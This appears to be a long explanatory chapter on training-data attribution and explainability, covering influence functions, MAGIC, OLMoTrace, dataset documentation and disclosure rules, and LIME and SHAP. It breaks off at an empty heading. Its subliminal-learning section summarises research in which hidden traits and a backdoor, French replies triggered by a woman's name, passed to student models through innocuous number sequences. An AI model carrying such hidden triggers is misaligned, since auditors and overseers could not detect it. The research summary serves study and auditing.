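The estimate is too small because the mean falls faster as 12 loses weight. If 12 has weight w and the other numbers keep a weight of 1, the mean is (12 + 12w) / (3 + w). Reducing w from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean by 0.86, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0 lowers it by another 1.14. The influence function applies the slope at w = 1, which is 1.5, to the whole reduction in w.

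This error is tiny when we delete one example from a large dataset. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the estimate would be off by one part in a thousand. The error matters more when we delete a group of examples. If we delete both 6 and 12, the two estimates add up to −1.5, but the mean drops to 3, a change of −3. Deleting 6 changes the mean only once 12 is gone. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for the curve, which brought estimates for groups closer to the results of retraining in linear models.

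Leave-one-out retraining can miss group effects too. If two training records contain the same fact, removing either one may not change the output, even though removing both would change it. Someone who tested the records one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

### Why the estimates go wrong in neural networks

The four-number model is unusually easy because it has a single best value of θ, training reaches that value exactly, and H is simple to calculate. Logistic regression is nearly as easy. When Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on MNIST images of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining for the 500 most influential images. They also reported a good match for a small neural network.

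In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks and found that the influence estimates often no longer matched the results of retraining. They compared the two using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the training examples in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For one MNIST test image, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The correlation also depended on training choices. In a tiny network that classified flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

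On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both test images gave correlations below 0.15. This result is harder to interpret because the retraining was unreliable. When the researchers continued training for two more passes without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

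- A network that starts again from random parameters can settle on a different solution from one that continues from its trained parameters. Influence functions are closer to the second case.
- H often has no inverse in a neural network, so practitioners add a small "damping" number to it. This has the side effect of holding the parameters near their current values.
- Most networks stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Retraining then mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of extra training.

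The remaining parts were the straight-line error, shown in the four-number example, and the error from approximating H⁻¹. Both were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks. The gap between −1.5 and −2 is therefore a real flaw in the method but not the main reason it fails for single deletions in neural networks. But the straight-line error increased sharply when the researchers removed more of the data.

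Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ denotes the parameters when training stopped, f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's prediction for training input xᵢ, and D measures how far that prediction has moved from the original one. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term, with damping λ, penalises movement away from θˢ. The PBRF describes how the network would change if it were made to fit z less well while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible.

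The evidence for this is strong but small in scale. In a simple network trained on MNIST, the estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. The researchers deleted only 20 examples in each experiment.

The PBRF may be enough for an engineer looking for mislabelled examples, and Bae and colleagues show that it works for this. It is less helpful for explaining where an output came from. If the lender told the refused applicant that one branch's records had lowered her score, she would take this to mean that a model trained without them would have scored her higher, which the PBRF doesn't establish.

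### Predicting the results of retraining

Researchers commonly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test how well an attribution method predicts the effects of retraining on different subsets of the training data. They draw many random subsets, for example by dropping a different 1% of the data each time, then train a model on each and record its loss on a test case. The attribution method predicts these losses without retraining, usually by adding up its scores for the dropped examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

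The score measures whether the predictions are in the right order, not whether their sizes are right. In the four-number table, every estimate is three quarters of the real change, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1 even though three of the four estimates are wrong. A method with a high LDS can therefore still be wrong about how much an output would have changed.

A further difficulty is that training is partly random. Two runs on the same data usually begin with different parameters and use the examples in a different order, so they produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the average squared error of an attribution method as

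(prediction − average result of retraining)² + variance of the results

No method can reduce the second term, because the training data didn't cause that variation. Ilyas and Engstrom removed it by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. This also makes the question more precise. It is now how this particular model would have turned out without an example, rather than how models trained without it would behave on average.

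Their method, also named MAGIC, computes the exact slope of the output with respect to each example's weight, without relying on H. Training is a series of small updates, each starting from the result of the last. MAGIC starts from the output and works backwards through every update, adding up how much each example's weight affected the output at that step. On the four numbers, it would still give −1.5 because it also extrapolates along a straight line, but it avoids the other errors that Bae and colleagues identified.

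Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small image classifier, MAGIC had an average LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. They became less accurate as the researchers dropped more of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a straight-line estimate.

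These are by far the best results of the methods compared here, but the Gemma experiment covered only the instruction data used for fine-tuning, not the much larger body of text from which the model first learned language. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard ones don't. One workaround is to run the first few hundred steps normally and start the analysis afterwards, but then the analysis can't account for the data used in those steps.

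Another problem is that explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, this was 15 minutes on one processor, and the older methods TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation they need stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows, whereas MAGIC has to start again for each one. Explaining a thousand outputs with MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

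*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by measuring a weighted mixture of many outputs in each backward pass. Its two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, choose a limited number of informative mixtures and estimate the individual outputs from them. With the same number of passes, both outperformed the alternatives on the goals they were designed for. The larger of the two test models had 92 million parameters, so it isn't clear how well the algorithms work for large language models.

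### Attribution in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models long before MAGIC. They used EK-FAC, which approximates H with smaller matrices that are easier to invert, and treated the PBRF as the quantity to estimate. They could not check their scores by retraining a large model thousands of times, so they read the top-ranked passages. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), these passages suggested that the scores depended more on the text's surface features than on its meaning.

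Sindlinger and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies that checked whether the top-ranked documents contained the facts a model had stated. Ruis and colleagues tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that their influence method, TrackStar, was worse at retrieving such documents than BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words.

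Neither result proves that the influence scores were wrong. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes retrieval benchmarks of this kind from tests that use retraining. The model may not have learned a fact from a particular document that states it, especially if hundreds of others state it too. A document that never states the fact may also have helped the model produce it. BM25 may therefore be better than influence scores at finding relevant text but worse at predicting what would happen if that text were missing from the training data.

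Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed every training sentence that contained it. They trained one model on all the data and another on the reduced data. If only the first model learned the property, they knew the removed sentences were responsible. They could then check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

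One of the rules concerns sentences such as "There are few cars", which is correct, and "There are all cars", which is not. The researchers calculated each training sentence's influence on both versions and took the difference:

contrast(z) = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect one

This should cancel out what the two versions share, such as the word "cars", and leave the part that concerns the rule. They tested four grammatical phenomena and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, using three approximations of H.

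The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property itself. How often they did, and how the others were relevant, depended on the property, the model's size and the approximation. This supports using influence functions to find sentences to investigate, but not presenting the top-ranked sentence as the source of an answer. The models were also small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

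A model can also learn something from examples that don't contain it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. By the counterfactual test, the removed phrases were therefore not necessary for this ability, even though they seem like its obvious source.

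It is also unclear how well influence scores predict the effects of changing a large model's training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. MAGIC made much better predictions for fine-tuning on Gemma, but it requires more computation than most people would use to explain a single answer.

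### Finding matching text with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, requires much less computation. It searches the full training data of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, more than 800 times the largest dataset in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment. A search takes about four and a half seconds.

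It is fast because the institute has already sorted the passages starting at every position in the training text into dictionary order. The program can look up the longest match for each part of an answer without scanning the whole collection. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by relevance to the conversation.

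In one example, an OLMo model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found the same words in a training document. A user could open the document, check where it came from and decide whether to trust it. In another example, the model solved a competition problem with a calculation that appeared word for word in its post-training data, which is reason to suspect that it had memorised that step.

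But OLMoTrace doesn't measure influence. Liu and colleagues chose word overlap because they assumed that matching documents are likely to be influential, and they warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output. To find out whether the Space Needle document mattered, someone would have to train the model without it and see whether the sentence changed. The sentence probably wouldn't change if nine other documents contained the same words.

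Exact matching also misses text that has changed only on the surface. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source was no longer at the top of the list.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which neither a search for matching text nor a careful reading of the data would have revealed what a model had learned. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

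1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, for example cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the teacher's animal.

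*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses a control student trained on numbers from a model that never received the instruction. The two students train on the same kind of data and differ only in which model wrote it. If the student trained on the teacher's numbers names cats much more often than the control, those numbers shaped its answers in the counterfactual sense.

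Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 10,000 number sequences per student. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing. The sequences can also transmit whether the teacher loved or hated something. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

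Nief and colleagues conclude, however, that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect weakened when they made this set much smaller or larger, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on using the same system prompt in testing as in training. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without that prompt. A preference for dolphins never transferred. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

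Other experiments suggest that the phenomenon extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number sequences from a suitable teacher raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Number sequences also passed on a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the student reply in French after seeing a woman's name, although the sequences contained neither names nor French. The backdoor students were also trained with LoRA, so the result widens the range of traits but does not answer Nief and colleagues' objection. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found a similar effect with paraphrases of ordinary text, though it was strong for only two of the five traits tested.

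Part of the effect comes from how often the teacher chooses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher had started a sequence with each number. In small models, the resulting sequences kept 40–92% of the effect. Much of the signal therefore belongs to the dataset as a whole, and examining the sequences one by one would not reveal it.

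Reading a dataset can show that a model had the opportunity to learn something, but it can't rule out that the model learned something else. An auditor who read all 10,000 number sequences would find no mention of wolves, but she would be wrong to infer that the sequences had no effect on the student model's answers. She could find the connection by training a control student, but only if she already suspected a trait and knew what to ask about. A record that the numbers came from a model told to love wolves would have given her that suspicion, which is one reason to keep records of where data came from as well as the data itself.

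## What data was used and why it was chosen

Records of where data came from often include a stated purpose for choosing it. The imaginary lender's might read, "We used five years of loans so that the model would reflect our current customers." Suppose the lender started with 10,000 loans, 2,000 of them from rural branches, and ran a program that deleted every record with an empty field. Rural clerks often left the "previous address" field blank, so the program deleted 1,500 rural loans and 500 others. This selection rule, "keep complete records", cut the rural share from 20% to about 6%. The file no longer reflected the lender's customers, though whoever wrote the stated purpose may have believed that it did.

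The deletions may have barely changed the model if rural borrowers repay as often as urban borrowers with the same income and debt. The lender's formula doesn't use previous addresses, so the lender could check this by training a second model on all 10,000 loans and comparing the scores.

Asking why data was used can thus mean asking about the purpose it was meant to serve, the rule that selected it, or its effect on the model, and people often know one of these without the others. The researchers who fine-tuned models on number sequences wrote the filtering rule, but nothing in the rule suggested that the student models would start naming wolves. An auditor who retrains the lender's first model without the badly kept branch records learns what effect those records had, but not why the lender used them.

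Published datasets often come with a stated purpose but no account of how the data was selected and prepared. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. They used a checklist to record what information appeared on the web page where users download each dataset. They found that 57 pages gave the dataset's purpose and 39 described how its creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, so at least 18 gave a purpose without describing the procedure. Only two pages described other procedures the creators could have used, which was the closest item on the checklist to a reason for their choice, while 95 described how people had already used the data.

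Rondina and colleagues checked whether information was present, not whether it was correct, and a separate paper may hold details that a download page lacks. Their figures are also old, since the study first appeared in 2023. They found that dataset creators tend to fill in whatever fields the repository's form has, which is probably still true. For example, all 50 datasets on OpenML and the UC Irvine repository had a licence description, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face.

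### What researchers count as data explainability

Ali and colleagues make data explainability one of the four axes of their survey, and by it they mostly mean techniques for describing what a dataset contains. They illustrate exploratory analysis with census records that developers use to train models to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Plots show that far fewer people earn above that amount than below it, and that the capital-loss column is mostly zeros. The income labels also differ between the training and test files, so testing the model would give a misleading result. Developers can fix these problems before training a model.

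Summary statistics alone can miss such problems, because datasets with similar averages and spreads can look different when plotted. Ali and colleagues therefore discuss visualisation at length, including methods that reduce data with many columns to two dimensions while keeping as much of its structure as possible.

They also include explainable features, which are inputs that a developer can easily assign a meaning to, and summaries that replace a large dataset with a few examples. One kind of summary combines prototypes, which are typical cases, with "criticisms", which are rare cases that the prototypes represent badly. In an experiment described in the survey, people who saw both made better decisions than people who saw only prototypes. For the lender, the prototypes might be a few ordinary borrowers, and a criticism one of the 500 remaining rural loans.

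None of these techniques traces an output to the training examples that shaped it. Case-based reasoning comes nearest. It compares a new case with stored training cases and shows the user the closest ones. But the closest cases aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the output most, as Koh and Liang's handwritten 7s illustrated. The techniques also don't recover the rule used to select the data. A plot of the lender's final file would show that 6% of the loans were rural, but nobody would find that suspicious without knowing that the figure was 20% before the program ran.

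The standard dataset descriptions covered in the survey include datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label. The label is modelled on those on packaged food and has modules for provenance, statistics, plots of pairs of variables, a probabilistic model and correlations with reference data. The last three modules seem to be little used, since Rondina and colleagues found none of them on any of the 100 pages they examined.

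The more recent *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same emphasis. It divides data explainability into visualisation, summary, relationships and quality. The main questions for these are, in effect, what the data looks like, what its characteristics are, how its parts relate to each other, and whether it is good enough. Judging whether a dataset is good enough doesn't explain why someone chose it over another. Paterakis and colleagues do ask for reasons elsewhere in the workflow, such as the rationale for choosing a performance metric, so they don't neglect reasons in general.

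### Asking the people who made the dataset

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a questionnaire for dataset creators, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components and list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Creators are supposed to read the questions before collecting any data and answer them as they work, so that a question they can't answer well might lead them to change their plans.

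Several of the questions ask for reasons outright:

- For what purpose did the creators make the dataset, and did they have a specific task or gap in mind?
- If the dataset is a sample that doesn't represent the larger set, why not? Creators may have wanted more variety, for instance, or been unable to get some of the data.
- If individual records lack information, why is it missing?
- If the creators recommend a way to divide the data into training and test portions, what is the rationale?

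Gebru and colleagues ask for the sampling strategy, including the probabilities if it was random, and for any cleaning or removal of records. They also ask whether the creators saved the raw data. This may be the most useful question for anyone who wants to check the answers, because a reader with the raw data can apply the stated sampling and cleaning steps and see whether they produce the published dataset.

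The lender's staff would have found the problem if they had filled in a datasheet carefully. To answer the second question, they would have had to compare the 8,000 loans they kept with the 10,000 they started with, and answering the third would have led them to the blank addresses. But a datasheet can't show how the data affects a particular model. Whoever writes it can warn that something about the data might cause trouble in later uses, but may be writing years before anyone trains that model.

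The ICO's guidance on data explanations separates "process-based" explanations, which cover how an organisation built and ran a system, from "outcome-based" ones, which cover a single decision. On the process side, the ICO lists:

- what training, validation and test data the organisation collected, from which sources and by what methods;
- who took part in choosing the data, who recorded or acquired it, and how the organisation vetted data from third parties;
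- how it assessed the data's quality and dealt with problems, for example by completing or removing records;
- how it divided the data between training, validation and testing;
- how its processing and labelling helped make the model explainable;
- what it did to make the data representative, relevant and accurate, and to reduce bias.

On the outcome side, the organisation identifies the input data behind the particular decision and where that data came from.

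The list includes who chose the data but not why they chose it. Reasons appear in a different part of the guidance, a checklist for an organisation's own staff, who should label their data with "the reasons why we have included it". The same checklist has a separate item for why the data was originally collected, which can be very different. For example, a shop may have collected purchase records to manage its stock, and a lender may have bought them years later to predict defaults. The ICO suggests that organisations tell the people they make decisions about where the data came from, how it was collected, its quality and how they fixed problems. An organisation could follow these suggestions, record its reasons internally, and still not tell the refused applicant why it used those loans.

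| Meaning of "why this data?" | In a datasheet | In the ICO's guidance | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Why the creators made the dataset | Reasons for including the data (staff checklist) | Compare it with plans and messages from the time |
| Selection rule | Sampling strategy; cleaning and removal of records | Collection methods; steps to complete or remove data | Apply the rule to the raw data |
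| Effect on the model | Only a warning about possible later problems | Only steps taken to prevent bias | Train on a different selection and compare |

### When the stated reason is wrong

The table's last column matters because an explanation of the data can be unfaithful, just as an explanation of a model's computation can. It is faithful if it correctly describes which data went into the model and how that data was chosen. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. The people who made the dataset write its datasheet, and they can be mistaken or leave things out.

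Even when a filter's purpose and rule are published, readers may not be able to tell what it removed until someone runs it and examines the deleted data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages that Google used to train language models. To keep out offensive material, Google's researchers had deleted every page that contained a word from a public blocklist, and Google had published both this rule and its purpose. In a sample of the deleted pages, less than a third belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. The blocklist had also removed 42% of the pages that an automatic classifier identified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it identified as white American English.

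The second study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), examined the quality filter OpenAI used to select web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter was a classifier that favoured text resembling collections OpenAI considered good, such as Wikipedia and books. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. It tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not correspond to other plausible signs of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes. "We selected high-quality text" was therefore a fair statement of OpenAI's aim, but the rule it applied was closer to "we selected text that resembles these collections".

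Gururangan and colleagues tested a reconstruction of OpenAI's filter, so its scores may differ from the original's. Both studies examined what filters keep and discard, but didn't measure how much filtering changes a model's answers. Still, their method is a good way to test a data explanation. It applies the rule to text whose properties are already known and checks whether the result fits the stated reason, so nobody has to guess whether the curators were sincere.

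Another safeguard is to have software record each step as it happens. The ICO describes PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording which data, people and processes contributed to a decision. A program can search these records for where data came from and who processed it. In the lender's case, such a record could have shown that a program deleted 2,000 loans on a certain day, without relying on staff's memory. The ICO adds that nobody has yet used provenance records to explain the model itself, so an organisation would need another method for that.

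Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, because automation would defeat the aim of making creators reflect on their choices. That seems right for explaining why data was chosen, since a log of deleted records doesn't contain the creators' reasons. But it seems wrong to rely on memory for the rules used to select data when software can record them exactly. The two kinds of documentation work best together, because readers can then compare what the creators meant to do with what their programs did.

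### How training-data explanations affect trust

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted datasheets, which are meant for people who build AI systems, for people who use those systems or are affected by their decisions. Their prototype answered questions about a system's training data under five headings: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. After interviewing 17 people, they dropped the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset because participants, though they understood the answers, rated them low on usefulness. The choice is understandable in a design for busy readers, but it removed information that an investigator might want first.

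In the main study, 27 people each considered four imaginary systems, in random order. Nine had experience of machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering but no machine learning experience, and ten had neither. For a system that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, the explanations contained red flags such as small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems with the data. For a university admissions system and one that identified speakers by voice, the data looked fairly balanced. Participants read each explanation and filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

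| Median rating | Scale | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| How far the explanation gave an idea of the data | 1–7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Ratings did not differ significantly by participants' level of expertise, but with only eight to ten people in each group, only a large difference could have been detected. Experts in the earlier interviews had worried that ordinary users wouldn't understand such explanations, but the beginners in the main study showed little sign of trouble understanding them. Two thirds of the participants named demographics as the most influential part. One machine learning expert said that if he were an Indian applicant and only 1% of the training data came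 from Indians, he would suspect that the system didn't suit his case.

The 4.5-point gap in trust is hard to interpret because the bail and facial expression systems always had the red flags. Some of the gap may reflect unease about computers recommending bail, whatever their training data. Showing each of the four systems with both balanced and flawed data would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the scenario. Anik and Bunt also left out a condition without explanations to cover more scenarios, so the ratings can't establish whether explanations raise or lower trust overall. In a shorter paper on the same work, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) add that participants were role-playing with fictional systems and reporting their own attitudes.

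The interviews provide some evidence that the ratings can't. All 27 participants said the explanations affected their trust. For 22, the content mattered, and one remarked that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". The other five trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed. One of these five said the organisations were trying to tell the truth about how they got everything.

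Anik and Bunt used fictional organisations in their study. They based the explanations on real datasets but altered details to create red flags and invented some of the missing information. That is normal in such a study, but it also shows that participants could judge the data only by its description. An organisation that described unbalanced data as balanced would presumably have gained as much trust as one that told the truth. A data explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful, and readers can rarely tell because they don't have the training data.

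### What developers have to disclose

Laws in the EU and California now require some AI developers to publish information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers name the main public datasets they used and state whether they also used licensed data, data from their users or synthetic data. For scraped text, they list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

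The template mainly covers sources. It doesn't require a provider to explain why it chose one source over another or how it decided which pages to keep from a domain, so two providers could list the same domains and have trained on very different text.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires more disclosure about purposes. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. They must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. The law therefore asks for reasons, but only in the form of stated purposes. A developer could write that it "filtered web text to improve quality", the kind of statement that Gururangan and colleagues found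 uninformative about which text a filter tends to keep.

Voluntary disclosure doesn't fill the gap. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score major AI developers on what they make public, reported an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. To check a stated reason, outsiders need the filter or a sample of what it rejected, and neither law requires developers to publish these.

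## Post hoc explanation by a separate method

A lender could publish its training data, fully document how it chose and filtered that data, and still be unable to tell an applicant why its neural network refused her a loan. The lender could run a second program that examines the trained network and produces a post hoc explanation. "Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", and the term has three senses that are easy to confuse.

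### What "post hoc" means

One sense of "post hoc" concerns timing. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, uses the term for methods applied to a model retroactively, and notes that these often work on intrinsically interpretable models too. The clerk's letter that copied out the lender's sum is exact but still post hoc in this sense.

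*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "post hoc" in another sense, to describe a second model created to explain the first. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku is such a model, and some of the explanations it produced were supported by tests on Haiku itself.

In everyday speech, a post hoc explanation is often a justification that someone makes up after deciding. Lipton mentions hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who design explanations to satisfy people may produce, deliberately or not, "misleading but plausible" ones.

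Whether an explanation is post hoc doesn't determine whether it is faithful. An explanation can come after training, or from a second model, without being made up. A lender could also make up a reason before it trains any model, by writing "we refused you on grounds of affordability" and sending that sentence to everyone it turns down. Some of the field's terms obscure this distinction. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports that Biran and Cotton called post hoc explanation "prediction interpretation and justification", but a reason can justify a prediction even if the model never used it.

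*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts post hoc methods in two further ways. A local method explains one output, while a global method explains the model's overall logic. A model-specific method works on only one type of model, while a model-agnostic method works on any. Model-agnostic methods usually treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading only its outputs. Such a method could not distinguish the calculator that looks up 7 × 8 in a table from the one that adds eight sevens.

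### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME. It imitates a complicated model with a simple one, called a surrogate, that only has to be accurate near the case in question. For a model that classifies text, it works as follows:

1. Describe the text as a list of yes/no features, one for whether each word is present.
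2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher if it is more like the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of words to the weighted outputs. The numbers in this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

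Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its yes/no description, f(z) is the original model's output and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity by ruling out any formula with more words than the user can handle.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the posts held out from training. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even a rough explanation was enough to show that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

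The same paper states that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. LIME is therefore designed for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the case. Even this can fail if the model's output curves sharply near the case, because LIME's formula is linear. Users can still measure how well the formula fits the altered copies and report the result with the explanation.

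Local explanations also depend on which cases count as near the one being explained. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists this as a weakness, because locality is hard to define and small changes to a case can produce a very different explanation.

### SHAP: dividing an output among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHapley Additive exPlanations, or SHAP. SHAP is a feature attribution method, so it gives each input a score for its share of the output. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. The score for feature i is

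φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The exclamation marks denote factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The score is the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

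Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one score per feature, only this rule has three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the starting value add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score doesn't fall.

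For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its average. Suppose the average applicant to the first imaginary lender earns £35,000, owes £20,000 and has missed 0.25 payments, which gives an average score of 60 + 35 − 10 − 2 = 83. The refused applicant earns £28,000, owes £16,000 and has missed one payment.

| Feature | Calculation | SHAP score |
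|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 × (28 − 35) | −7 |
| Debt | −0.5 × (16 − 20) | +2 |
| Missed payments | −8 × (1 − 0.25) | −6 |

The scores add up to −11, the difference between 83 and her 72. Debt has a positive score because she owes less than average, even though every pound of debt lowers her total. She would be wrong to read "+2" as advice to keep the debt, since clearing it would have won her the loan.

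For other models, the exact calculation needs the expected output for every possible set of features, and a model with 20 features has more than a million such sets. SHAP programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample of sets. Many also treat the features as independent, so they may combine one applicant's age with another's employment history and run the model on a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

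### Three models with the same scores

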